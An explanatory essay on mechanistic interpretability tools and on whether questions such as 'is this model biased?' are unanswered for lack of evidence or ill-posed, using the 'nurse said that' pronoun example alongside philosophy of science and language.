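# Ill-Posed Questions in Interpretability: Telling Missing Evidence from an Incoherent Concept

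## What interpretability research asks, and what a construct is

Interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in its mechanistic branch try to explain a network's behaviour using the numbers it computes between input and output. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data, and nobody writes the rules it follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can read every parameter exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter the computation at any point, yet still do not understand why the network generalises as it does.

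Interpretability researchers often ask whether a property such as bias, belief or deception is present in a network, and if so, where. Some of these questions stay open because nobody has gathered the right evidence yet, and others because the word for the property does not pick out anything that evidence could settle. The two cases look much alike from the outside, since in both, experiments accumulate and researchers keep disagreeing.

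### From text to a probability

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it to them. One part of the layer, the attention heads, carries information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the last word can come to hold information about an earlier one. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a running sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

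$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ stands for the starting vectors and $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, and a neuron is a single unit with one activation at each position. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to compute a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

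*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that recurs throughout the literature. The study mainly used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After the words "The nurse said that", the model in the paper's worked example assigns a probability of about 22.4% to "she" as the next word and about 3.1% to "he".

### The tools

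A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the model's activations, usually at one layer. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations, though later layers may not use it, as Barez and colleagues stress.

Ablation means switching off a part of the model, for instance by setting a neuron's activation to zero, and comparing the output before and after. A large change is evidence that the part matters. No change is weaker evidence that the part doesn't matter, because other parts may carry the same information. Other parts may also partly compensate for the loss, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes. A related method, patching, replaces the part's activation with the one it would have had on a different input.

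Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. The researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of examples and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This changes the text the model produces or its probabilities.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour of interest. It can be drawn as a diagram and scored on how well it reproduces that behaviour. In *GKnow*, a study of gender in language models, Veloso and Schütze (2026) search for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of the model's behaviour on a given task.

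A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few elements, called features, from a very large set. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations, with a penalty for every feature it uses. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The researcher sees a list of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and infers a description from them, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

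With each of these tools, the researcher names the property. A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples. An ablation shows an effect on whichever output the researcher chose to measure, a steering vector depends on the two sets of examples used to build it, and a circuit reproduces performance on a particular dataset. Vig and colleagues, for example, patched attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 and found that 10 of its 144 heads were enough to match the effect of patching all of them. They concluded that gender bias is sparse, meaning concentrated in few components. More exactly, they located the heads that move a certain ratio of probabilities. Their conclusion also assumes that this ratio measures bias, which the localisation experiment did not test.

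### Constructs

A construct is a property that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from measurements. The term comes from the social sciences. Height is not a construct, because you can measure it directly with a tape measure. Intelligence and anxiety are the standard examples from psychology, and *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, uses both. A psychologist sees answers to test items and infers the trait behind them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats any capability of a language model as a construct. A reasoning benchmark, for example, measures the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and the claim that the model reasons well is an inference from that share.

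The usual way to make the inference explicit is a measurement model, a set of equations that ties the construct to what researchers can observe. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) illustrates it with temperature and two thermometers. Call the true temperature $\tau$ and the two readings $x_1$ and $x_2$. Then

$$x_1 = w_1\tau + \epsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = w_2\tau + \epsilon_2$$

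where each $w$ says how strongly a reading responds to the temperature and each $\epsilon$ is that thermometer's own error. If both instruments respond to the same thing, their readings should rise and fall together. Social scientists call this convergent validity. They also ask for discriminant validity, which requires that measurements of one construct should not track some different construct equally well. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which carries these standards over to language technology, insists that both are matters of evidence and that a researcher cannot establish either by definition.

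The temperature example makes the procedure look easier than it is, because physics defines $\tau$ as the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a substance before anyone reads a thermometer. Nothing comparable defines bias, belief or deception in a language model. Probe accuracies and ablation effects correspond to the thermometer readings, but researchers have to specify for themselves what those results measure.

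### "The nurse said that"

A model completes "The nurse said that" with "she". Is that bias, knowledge of how the word is used, or both?

The case for calling it bias is simple. The sentence gives no information about this nurse's gender, and the model nevertheless favours one pronoun. Vig and colleagues turn this into a measure by dividing the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by that of the stereotypical one:

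$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14$$

By this definition, an unbiased model would score exactly 1. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1, so the occupation word has a large effect on the pronoun. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of interpretability methods, calls comparing "she" with "he" a natural way to measure the stereotype.

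But developers train such a model to predict text. If writers follow "nurse" with "she" more often than with "he", a model that has learned this has learned something true about English usage, and it would predict worse if it gave the two pronouns equal probability. Both descriptions can be true, because information may be accurate about a population and still be unfair to apply to an individual.

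Suppose a researcher looks for the answer inside the model. They train a probe on activations at the occupation word to separate occupations that people associate with women from those they associate with men, and it classifies 95 of 100 new occupations correctly. The activations clearly carry information about gender and occupation, but they would do so both in a model with a stereotype and in one with an accurate record of which pronouns follow which nouns. If the researcher took the labels from employment statistics instead of people's associations, the probe would score about the same to the extent that the two sets of labels agree.

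Suppose next that the researcher finds forty neurons whose ablation makes "she" and "he" equally likely after "The nurse said that" but does not change the probability of "she" after "The woman said that". This would be a cleaner result than Veloso and Schütze obtained. They distinguish factual gender, where the meaning of the word determines the pronoun (woman/she), from stereotypical gender (nurse/she), and in the two models they tested, ablating the neurons most relevant to the stereotype also damaged the factual link. But even the cleaner result would not answer the nurse question. One researcher could say the forty neurons encode a bias, another could say they store correct information about how people write about nurses, and both would predict the same numbers before and after the ablation. Veloso and Schütze classify nurse/she as bias from the start, which is reasonable for their purpose,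 but their experiments do not test that choice.

Steering provides a real example. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they describe as related to awareness of gender bias in professions. The passages that activate it most are mostly statements of fact or opinion about who does which job, such as the claim that female nurses in the US outnumber male nurses by roughly ten to one. When asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unmodified model used a mixture of "she" and "he". With the feature held at five times its maximum observed value, the model used only feminine pronouns and produced comments that women have historically dominated the profession and that such usage shows the influence of gender stereotypes. The intervention worked, but steering this one feature produced a stereotyped completion, information about the profession and a comment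 on stereotyping. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features, and note that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

Finer experiments than these may not settle the disagreement. Hu and colleagues argue that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, and they recommend further experiments to tell the rival accounts apart. That is good advice when the accounts predict different results, but here they need not. Suppose the researcher has traced the computation completely and found that the model stores the rate at which "she" follows "nurse" in its training text, retrieves it at this point and sets its probabilities accordingly. The two researchers could still disagree about whether to call this bias, even with nothing left to learn about the mechanism.

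Some questions about stereotypes do have an answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that supply the pronoun in advance. In one, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", a sentence about a customer then uses "she", and the model must fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The right answer is "they". A model that repeats the most recent pronoun will produce "she", and one that goes by the occupation will produce "he". Trinley and colleagues swapped parts of the activations between such texts in six recent open models. At the best layer for each model, swapping the part that they associate with the stereotype produced the stereotypical pronoun in 60% to 90% of cases, although they caution that on this mixed set of texts different mechanisms sometimes score alike because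 they predict the same word. Whether the occupation overrides the text is an answerable question here because the earlier sentences establish the correct pronoun, whereas "The nurse said that" has no earlier sentence to establish one.

### Construct incoherence

A question is ill-posed if no fact answers it as it stands. "Construct incoherence", which is not an established technical term, means here that a question is ill-posed because its target concept is faulty. A related, established term is construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. A test can lack construct validity even when the phenomenon is well defined, as when a broken thermometer fails to measure temperature. If the construct is incoherent, a better instrument would not help. The fault takes three forms, and the nurse sentence can illustrate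 any of them, depending on what the person asking means by "bias".

- A specification is missing. Bias is a departure from some standard, and the question does not name one. Measured against equal probabilities, a ratio of 0.14 leans heavily towards "she". Measured against the ten-to-one headcount in the passage above, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.10, it leans slightly towards "he". (The headcount is a figure from a web text, and how often nurses are women is not the same as how often writers use "she", but the arithmetic shows how much hangs on the choice.)
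- The target is inseparable from its contrast. If "bias" means the tendency to expect "she" after "nurse", and "knowledge of usage" means that same tendency, then nothing could increase one and leave the other as it was. To ask which of them the model has is to ask about a difference that does not exist. This is a stronger condition than the one Veloso and Schütze report, in which the same neurons serve two functions that the researchers have already told apart. Theirs is a discovery about two particular networks, and it could have come out otherwise.
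- The concept makes demands that cannot all be met. Someone may require an unbiased model to predict text as accurately as possible and also to give "she" and "he" equal probability after every occupation. If "she" in fact follows "The nurse said that" more often than "he" does, no model satisfies both requirements, and a search for one that does will fail however long it goes on.

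## Missing evidence and ill-posed questions

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of the nurse sentence and still disagree about whether the model is biased, but that alone doesn't show that their question has no answer. Disagreement also persists when evidence is hard to get, and people have answered questions within a few decades of others declaring them unanswerable.

A question can be open for any of three reasons. The simplest is that it has an answer but the evidence is missing. For example, nobody knows how much ablating a given neuron in a newly released model changes the ratio of "he" to "she" until somebody runs the experiment.

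Sometimes a question has an answer, but no amount of the available kind of evidence can determine it. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Imagine a satellite that measures the gravity of a perfectly round planet from orbit. Newton proved that a solid planet of uniform density and a hollow shell of the same mass would pull on the satellite with the same force, so more orbits would not help. The planet is still either solid or hollow, and a seismometer on its surface could show which. A researcher who sees only a language model's outputs is in a similar position, because two networks can give the same probabilities for every text but compute them differently.

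Other questions have no answer until the researcher rewrites them. "Is this completion biased?" seems to be one of these without a stated standard for bias.

### Questions as sets of answers

To say that a question has no answer, you need some account of what an answer is. A common approach in the philosophy of language, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* surveys, identifies a question with the set of its possible answers:

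$$Q = \{A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_n\}$$

The question "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has two possible answers, "There was a quorum at the meeting" and "There was no quorum at the meeting". Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel call these direct answers in *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976), which supplied much of the vocabulary for analyzing questions. A direct answer gives exactly the information requested, but it can be false.

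On Belnap and Steel's definition, a question presupposes a statement if that statement has to be true for any direct answer to be true. The quorum question presupposes that the meeting took place. If it didn't, the right reply is "The meeting did not take place". This is a corrective answer because it denies a presupposition, and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer. The philosopher P. F. Strawson described a similar relation between statements. In Rumfitt's (1998) example in *Presupposition*, "Kepler died in misery" presupposes that Kepler existed, and if he didn't, the statement is neither true nor false.

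In both missing evidence and underdetermination, some answer $A_i$ in $Q$ is true. The two differ in whether more evidence of the same kind would rule out the other answers. An ill-posed question has no true $A_i$, either because a presupposition fails or because its wording does not yet specify which set of answers is meant.

When a question's presupposition is false, that is often an ordinary empirical finding. For example, "Which layer of this network stores its gender bias?" presupposes that a single layer does. A researcher who finds the relevant computation spread over nine layers has answered the question by correcting that presupposition. The question also presupposes that the network has a gender bias. An experiment may be less useful for testing this, since someone first has to say what would count as a gender bias.

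"Is the nurse completion bias or knowledge?" works like "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain or in Germany?" Read as a choice between alternatives, the question about Jones presupposes that he lives in one of the three countries. The question about the nurse presupposes that bias and knowledge are different things and that the completion is one of them. "Both" is therefore a corrective answer, and so is "these are two names for the same tendency", which is the inseparable form of construct incoherence. A request for the model that satisfies two incompatible requirements presupposes that such a model exists. The remaining form, a missing specification, is different because the question does not yet have a definite set of answers.

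Why-questions have presuppositions as well. Sylvain Bromberger, who gave the first influential account of them in 1966, gave their general form as "Why is it the case that $p$?", which presupposes $p$. "Why is this model biased against male nurses?" has no correct answer unless the model is biased against male nurses. Bas van Fraassen added in 1980 that a why-question also needs a contrast. Someone who asks why the model wrote "she" might mean rather than "he", rather than "they", or rather than the nurse's name, and the explanations could involve different parts of the network. Van Fraassen argued that a sentence like this doesn't express a particular why-question until someone supplies the contrast.

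He also described questions that arise properly and still have no answer. Suppose ten people have untreated syphilis, which leads to paresis, a form of paralysis, in some patients purely by chance, and only John develops it. There may be no answer to why John developed paresis and the other nine did not, because nothing favoured him. We can still explain why he developed it and Bill and Sarah did not, because they never had syphilis. Language models provide a close parallel, because they usually generate text by drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities. If the same prompt yields "she" on one run and "he" on another, the activations up to that word can be identical in both runs, and nothing in the network explains the difference. A researcher can still explain why "she" is the more probable of the two.

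Theorists disagree about which responses count as answers. Most would reject "someone over three inches tall" as an answer to "Who was President of the USA in 1978?", but one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey counts it as a correct answer. A claim that a question has no answer therefore depends on what its author would accept as an answer, and it helps to list the candidate answers beforehand.

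### Hadamard's conditions

The term "well-posed" comes from mathematics. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea in the early twentieth century for the equations of physics. Suppose the task is to find an unknown $x$ from data $d$, where $F(x) = d$. The problem is well-posed if it meets three conditions:

- a solution $x$ exists for the data
- there is only one
- it changes continuously with the data, so that a small enough error in $d$ causes only a small error in $x$.

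The equation $x^2 = -1$ has no real solution, so it fails on existence. The satellite's problem fails on uniqueness, since a solid planet and a hollow one both fit the data.

Continuity is the least obvious condition, and recovering a car's speed from a record of its position shows why it is there. Speed is the slope of position over time. Add to the record a tiny, rapid wiggle,

$$e(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sin(n^2 t), \qquad e'(t) = n\cos(n^2 t)$$

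With $n = 100$, the wiggle never changes the position by more than 0.01, but it changes the calculated speed by as much as 100. A larger $n$ makes the error in the position data smaller and the error in the calculated speed larger. The car did have a definite speed, but to recover it an engineer has to add an assumption, such as a limit on how fast a car can accelerate.

Hadamard's sense of "ill-posed" is therefore wider than the philosophical one, which covers only questions that no fact answers. A mathematician would call the satellite's problem and the speed problem ill-posed, even though the planet is either solid or not and the car was moving at some speed. Solving them requires other data or a justified assumption, but doesn't require changing what the questions mean. The continuity condition is still a useful warning for interpretability. If slightly rewording the prompts moved "the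 bias neurons" to a different part of the network, each run would produce an answer, but we would have little reason to trust any of them.

### The composition of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could hope to determine the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but would never by any means learn their chemical composition. He reasoned, in a passage the American Institute of Physics quotes in *Comte's Bad Prediction*, that astronomers can only look at the stars, so they cannot carry out any investigation that does not come down to visual observation.

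The first clues that Comte was wrong were already in print. In papers of 1817 and 1823, Joseph Fraunhofer had reported dark lines at particular wavelengths in the spectra of the Sun and a few bright stars. Some of the lines were common to several stars and others were not. Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, suggests that Comte had not read these papers. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched Fraunhofer's D lines to the bright lines of sodium in the laboratory and inferred that the Sun contains sodium. He later identified iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium in its outer layers. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about 50 stars. For one, Aldebaran, they recorded the positions of 70 lines and reported nine elements.

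Four of the nine, including mercury, rested on misidentified lines. The question was still well posed, because a claim about mercury in Aldebaran can be shown to be wrong. Measuring the amounts took much longer because it required a theory of how atoms absorb light and lose electrons at high temperatures. In 1925 Cecilia Payne used the new theory to estimate the relative abundances of 18 elements. She found that hydrogen and helium dominate, a result so surprising that she doubted it herself. Hearnshaw dates quantitative analysis of the stars to about a century after Comte's prediction.

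Throughout this history, nobody had to revise the question. When Kirchhoff said that the Sun contains sodium, he meant the same substance he had burned in his laboratory. Comte was right that astronomers had only light to go on, but he badly underestimated how much they could learn from it, and so he mistook missing evidence for a permanent limit. To show that a kind of evidence can never decide a question, you need an argument about that kind of evidence, such as Newton's proof about gravity outside a sphere. That proof applies only to gravity and is no reason to think that seismometer readings couldn't decide the same question.

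### Two flashes of lightning

Lightning strikes a railway embankment at two distant places, A and B. Did the strikes happen at the same time? Einstein (1920), in *Relativity*, first settles on a procedure for answering this. An observer stands halfway between A and B with a pair of mirrors that show both places at once. If the light from the two strikes reaches the observer together, the strikes were simultaneous.

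Suppose it does, and suppose a very long train is travelling from A towards B, with a passenger midway between the places on the train where the lightning hit. As judged from the embankment, the passenger is level with the observer when the lightning strikes, but she is moving towards B, so the light from B reaches her before the light from A. The same procedure, applied on the train, therefore puts the strike at B first.

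Neither has made a mistake. If people on the embankment find that the strikes are $\Delta x$ apart in distance and $\Delta t$ apart in time, then passengers on a train moving at speed $v$ find a time difference of

$$\Delta t' = \frac{\Delta t - v\,\Delta x/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Take $\Delta t = 0$, a distance of 300 metres, which light covers in about one microsecond, and an absurdly fast train at $0.6c$. The formula gives $-0.6/0.8 = -0.75$, so for the passengers the strike at B came three quarters of a microsecond earlier.

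More clocks would not settle whether the two lightning strikes were simultaneous. Everyone, on the train or off it, already agrees on what each clock showed when the lightning hit beside it. The question does not specify the motion of the frame of reference, and the answer depends on it. The strikes were simultaneous relative to the embankment but not relative to the train. Einstein concludes that a statement about the time of an event means nothing until we know which reference body it refers to.

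Some questions about the order of events are still well-posed. If a light signal could have travelled from one event to the other, observers in all frames agree on which came first, so they all place lightning before the thunder it caused. Similarly, some questions about bias are well-posed. Trinley and colleagues' question about the technician has an answer, even if the one about the nurse does not.

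How much does one have to add before a question has an answer? For simultaneity, even this is in dispute. Imagine sending a light signal from A at time $t_1$ to a mirror at B, which reflects it back to A at time $t_2$. Einstein treats the reflection as simultaneous with the moment halfway between. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that any moment

$$t_1 + \varepsilon\,(t_2 - t_1), \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1$$

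would do as well, and that $\varepsilon = 1/2$ is a convention. If the round trip takes two microseconds, Einstein's choice puts the reflection one microsecond after the signal left, and $\varepsilon = 1/4$ puts it at half a microsecond. The second choice implies that light travels faster on the way out than on the way back. It may seem that an experiment could rule this out, but measuring a one-way speed takes synchronised clocks at both ends, and how to synchronise them is the point at issue.

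According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conventionality of Simultaneity*, defenders of the convention argue that every proposed measurement fails because the same experiment can be described consistently with the clocks set differently. Their opponents rely on a theorem that David Malament proved in 1977. It shows that, under some further conditions, Einstein's simultaneity relation is the only one that can be defined from an observer's path and the facts about which events can influence which. Critics question those conditions, and the debate continues. Everyone in it accepts that a frame is needed, but they disagree about whether a second choice remains afterwards. A philosopher who thought that light had a true one-way speed that no measurement could reveal would call the case underdetermination.

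### Uncertainty and incompleteness

Machine learning researchers made a similar distinction early on. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that people need explanations of a system when they have formulated the problem incompletely, and they distinguished this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it. But a bank that wants a fair classifier for loan applications may have a notion of fairness too abstract to write into the system, and that gap can't be quantified in the same way.

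Their category is wider than ill-posed questions. It includes the safety of a complex system, where nobody can list every scenario in which it might fail. If it is clear what would count as a failure, that could be missing evidence on a very large scale. It also includes conflicts between two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accurate prediction, where someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The loan example is the closest to the nurse sentence.

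Doshi-Velez and Kim reasonably recommend explanations as one way to make such gaps visible. For example, a bank that learns its classifier relies on postcodes may realise it never decided whether using them was acceptable. The bank would still have to make that decision itself, however detailed the explanation.

### Carnap's two kinds of question

Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) is a well-known source of the idea that some apparently factual questions are really decisions. To talk about a new kind of thing, such as numbers, people adopt new words and rules for using them, which Carnap calls a linguistic framework. Internal questions are the ones people ask within a framework. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is internal to the framework of numbers, and we answer it by logic. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is internal to the framework of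 everyday objects, and we answer it by looking.

External questions, such as whether numbers really exist or whether the world of objects is real, concern the framework as a whole. Philosophers have argued about these for centuries, and Carnap thought they could not settle them because the questions were "framed in a wrong way". To be real, in the scientific sense, is to have a place in the system, so the word does not apply to the system itself. We can still ask the practical question of whether to adopt the framework's way of speaking. Facts about how simple or fruitful the framework is bear on that choice, but these are matters of degree and don't call for a yes or no.

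Carnap separates three things that someone might mean by "Are there really space-time points?", and we can do the same with "Is there really bias in this network?" Someone who has adopted Vig and colleagues' ratio, with 1 as the unbiased value, can treat it as an internal question and compute the answer. Someone else may mean "Should we use this ratio as our definition of bias?", which calls for a decision. A third person may be asking the empirical question of whether the definition is useful, for example whether models that score far from 1 also treat job applicants differently. Two people can argue for a long time without noticing that they mean different questions.

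The comparison is limited because Carnap was writing about whole systems of entities, while bias is one contested concept within a language that everyone already speaks. Scholars also disagree about what he meant by a framework, as *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton, 2021) discusses. On Matti Eklund's reading, a framework is simply a natural language such as English, so researchers who disagree in English about bias already share a framework, and the distinction would not separate them.

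### Barring the contested word

David Chalmers offers a more practical test, which applies to disputes between particular people and doesn't require a theory of frameworks. *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts from a story by William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing from north of it to east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. The dispute is verbal because the people arguing agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel.

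The test is to stop using the contested word and see whether any disagreement remains. The parties look for a sentence without that word that they still dispute and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the original dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question too. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute is substantive. If they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to dispute once they stop using "planet".

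In the nurse example, the two researchers would have to state their disagreement without the word "bias" or near-synonyms such as "prejudice". They might disagree about whether the model favours "she" more strongly than its training text does, which is an empirical question they can investigate by counting. They might instead agree about the counts but disagree about whether a program that drafts reference letters should write "she" for a nurse whose gender is unspecified. That is also a real disagreement, but it is about how the program should behave, and examining the activations will not resolve it. If they agree on all of this, it is hard to see what they were disputing.

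Chalmers allows for an exception. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people barred from using it could still have a moral disagreement but would be unable to state it. The researchers could have a similar problem if they barred "should" and "fair" as well. Chalmers also stresses that words sometimes matter. Whether an act counts as torture may be a verbal issue on one level and still have grave consequences, and the same could be true of "bias" where a law or company policy uses the term.

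A verbal dispute doesn't always involve an ill-posed question. Chalmers imagines that both parties in the squirrel story mean by "go round" whatever their community means, and that the community has one settled meaning. The question then has an answer and one of them is wrong about the language, although arguing about the squirrel is still pointless. Researchers can use the test to decide whether to stop arguing about the network, but to show that their question has no answer, someone must still identify what is wrong with it. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* cautions that one needs strong evidence before telling people who have argued carefully for years that they disagree only about words.

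### The objection from verificationism

All this may sound like verificationism, the doctrine that a statement is meaningful only if it is true or false by definition or if some possible observation would count for or against it. Its most famous proponents were the logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s. The principle itself seems to be neither true by definition nor testable by observation, and attempts to state it precisely tended to rule out parts of science or let in the metaphysics it was meant to exclude. It also encourages people to mistake the limits of their instruments for limits on what is true. These objections apply to calling a question ill-posed if that only means "we can't think of an experiment that would settle it".

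Some of the sources give reason for the suspicion. Before his train example, Einstein writes that the concept of simultaneity does not exist for the physicist until he has a way to discover whether it applies in an actual case. The philosopher Barry Stroud read Carnap's rejection of external questions as an application of the verification criterion. *Stroud's Carnap (2002)* disputes that reading, arguing that Carnap was replying to critics who thought his use of abstract entities conflicted with his empiricism. Carnap's own wording somewhat supports the milder reading. He suspects that the question whether numbers exist is a pseudo-question "unless and until" philosophers give it a clear interpretation, which leaves it to them to supply one.

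Missing evidence is never enough to show that a question is ill-posed. Anyone who calls a question ill-posed has to name a presupposition that fails or a specification that is missing, and give a reason to believe that it fails or is missing. Comte could say that nobody knew how to analyse a star, but he could not have said what was wrong with asking whether Sirius contains iron. The satellite's case is harder because we have a proof that one kind of evidence will never settle whether the planet is solid or hollow, yet nobody concludes that it is neither. For the lightning strikes, by contrast, we can state the missing parameter, show that the answer changes with it, and give the answer for each value. That argument does not depend on Einstein's remark about concepts.

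The verdict that the question has no answer therefore depends on special relativity being right about the structure of space and time. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained the same observations by assuming an ether at rest, in which moving clocks slow down and moving rods contract. On that view the strikes are either truly simultaneous or not, but no experiment can reveal which. Someone who accepted it would say that simultaneity is underdetermined. Physicists prefer special relativity because it makes the same predictions without assuming a state of rest that nobody can detect, which is a good reason but not a proof.

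Someone who believes in objective moral facts can make a similar reply. They may hold that there is a truth about how a model ought to treat nurses, whether or not anyone has stated it, and that "Is this biased?" is a question about that truth. They could be right, in which case the question has an answer. But the answer would depend on ethics as well as on the network, so a researcher who reports only activations would still have left out the moral truth needed to settle it.

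### Quine's doubt

A deeper difficulty is that the distinction between missing evidence and a missing specification seems to assume that we can tell questions of fact from questions of meaning. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that no sharp line separates statements that are true because of what their words mean from those that are true because of how the world is. He held that we test our beliefs together, so when an observation conflicts with them, we can give up any of several, including some that looked like definitions.

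The history of science has many such cases. Astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, after they had found other bodies of comparable size in the outer solar system. They seem to have both learned something about Pluto and changed the meaning of "planet". Before 1905, physicists had no reason to think that asking whether two events were simultaneous left out a parameter, the frame of reference. They came to think so because of what they had learned about light.

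Many philosophers regard Carnap's distinction as refuted, largely because of Quine, but Bird (2003) argues in *Carnap's internal and external questions* that the criticisms leave the distinction's central points intact. Even if Quine is right, some questions can still be less well-posed than others. Similarly, a tomato is still red even though there is no sharp boundary between orange and red. More clock readings still wouldn't establish whether the two strikes were simultaneous.

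Quine's argument does imply that no one can establish, by reflecting on the word "bias" alone, that a question about bias will never have an answer, because later findings may give people reason to use the word differently. Sometimes researchers will both learn something about a network from a new experiment and sharpen their definition as a result, and it will make little sense to ask how much of the progress came from each. Carnap's clean division between choosing a framework and working inside it is hard to maintain in such cases.

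Chalmers tries to rebuild a more modest version of the distinction from disputes, without a prior theory of meaning. Where he draws it depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on, so it can change as they learn more. That may be enough for two researchers deciding whether to run another experiment on the nurse sentence. Each can say which result would change their mind. If neither can think of one, they have a good reason to look for a missing specification, although they haven't shown that one is missing.

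## Stating what would be measured

The first check on a question such as "Is this the bias feature?" is to write down the quantity that would answer it. This quantity, called the estimand, is the number a researcher would report if they could compute it without error. One example is the average of $p(\text{he})/p(\text{she})$ in a given model over a fixed list of 200 occupations, using the sentence "The ___ said that". The list and the sentence are part of the estimand, because changing either could change the number. An estimator is a procedure for approximating the estimand, such as running the model on 50 of the occupations chosen at random. Researchers have to specify the estimand before they can judge an estimator.

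Everyday questions often fail this check. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) studies such questions on a Reddit forum. In one example, someone asks whether chiropractors are considered doctors. A reply explains how chiropractors train and who uses the title, but the asker wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines. Each of these narrower questions has an answer. The asker knew which one they meant and could state it, but a researcher who asks whether a model is biased may not have decided which narrower question they mean.

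### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have a standard way to make this choice explicit. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt it from a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

- the background concept, which takes in everything people mean by a term
- the systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to things people can observe
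- the measurement instrument, such as a classifier, a scoring rule or a set of instructions for annotators
- the measurements themselves.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To systematise it, a researcher might pick women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then look for linguistic patterns that demean them, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The researcher then defines the quantity to be measured as the total number of times these patterns occur in a model's output. Building the instrument means deciding who does the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers) and writing their instructions. Applying the instrument to a sample of outputs gives the measurements.

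The levels separate objections to the definition from objections to the instrument. The definition needs work if its patterns leave out common slurs, and the instrument needs work if annotators keep missing a pattern that the definition includes. In the nurse example, someone who objects that writers do use "she" more often for nurses is questioning the systematised concept, in which any departure from equal probability counts as bias. Someone who objects that "said that" is an odd phrase to test is questioning the instrument. Wallach and colleagues add that people with no training in machine learning can join the argument about a definition if it is written down.

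Faulty instruments can do a lot of harm even when nobody disputes the concept being measured. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe a problem that Human Rights Watch found in the UK's Universal Credit benefit system, which measured monthly income by totalling a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and so lose benefits. Everyone could agree on what a monthly wage was, so a better procedure would fix the error.

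Fairness is different because people hold conflicting views of what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct. They argue that researchers who compare mathematical definitions of fairness are arguing about values, even though they appear to be arguing about the best way to measure one thing.

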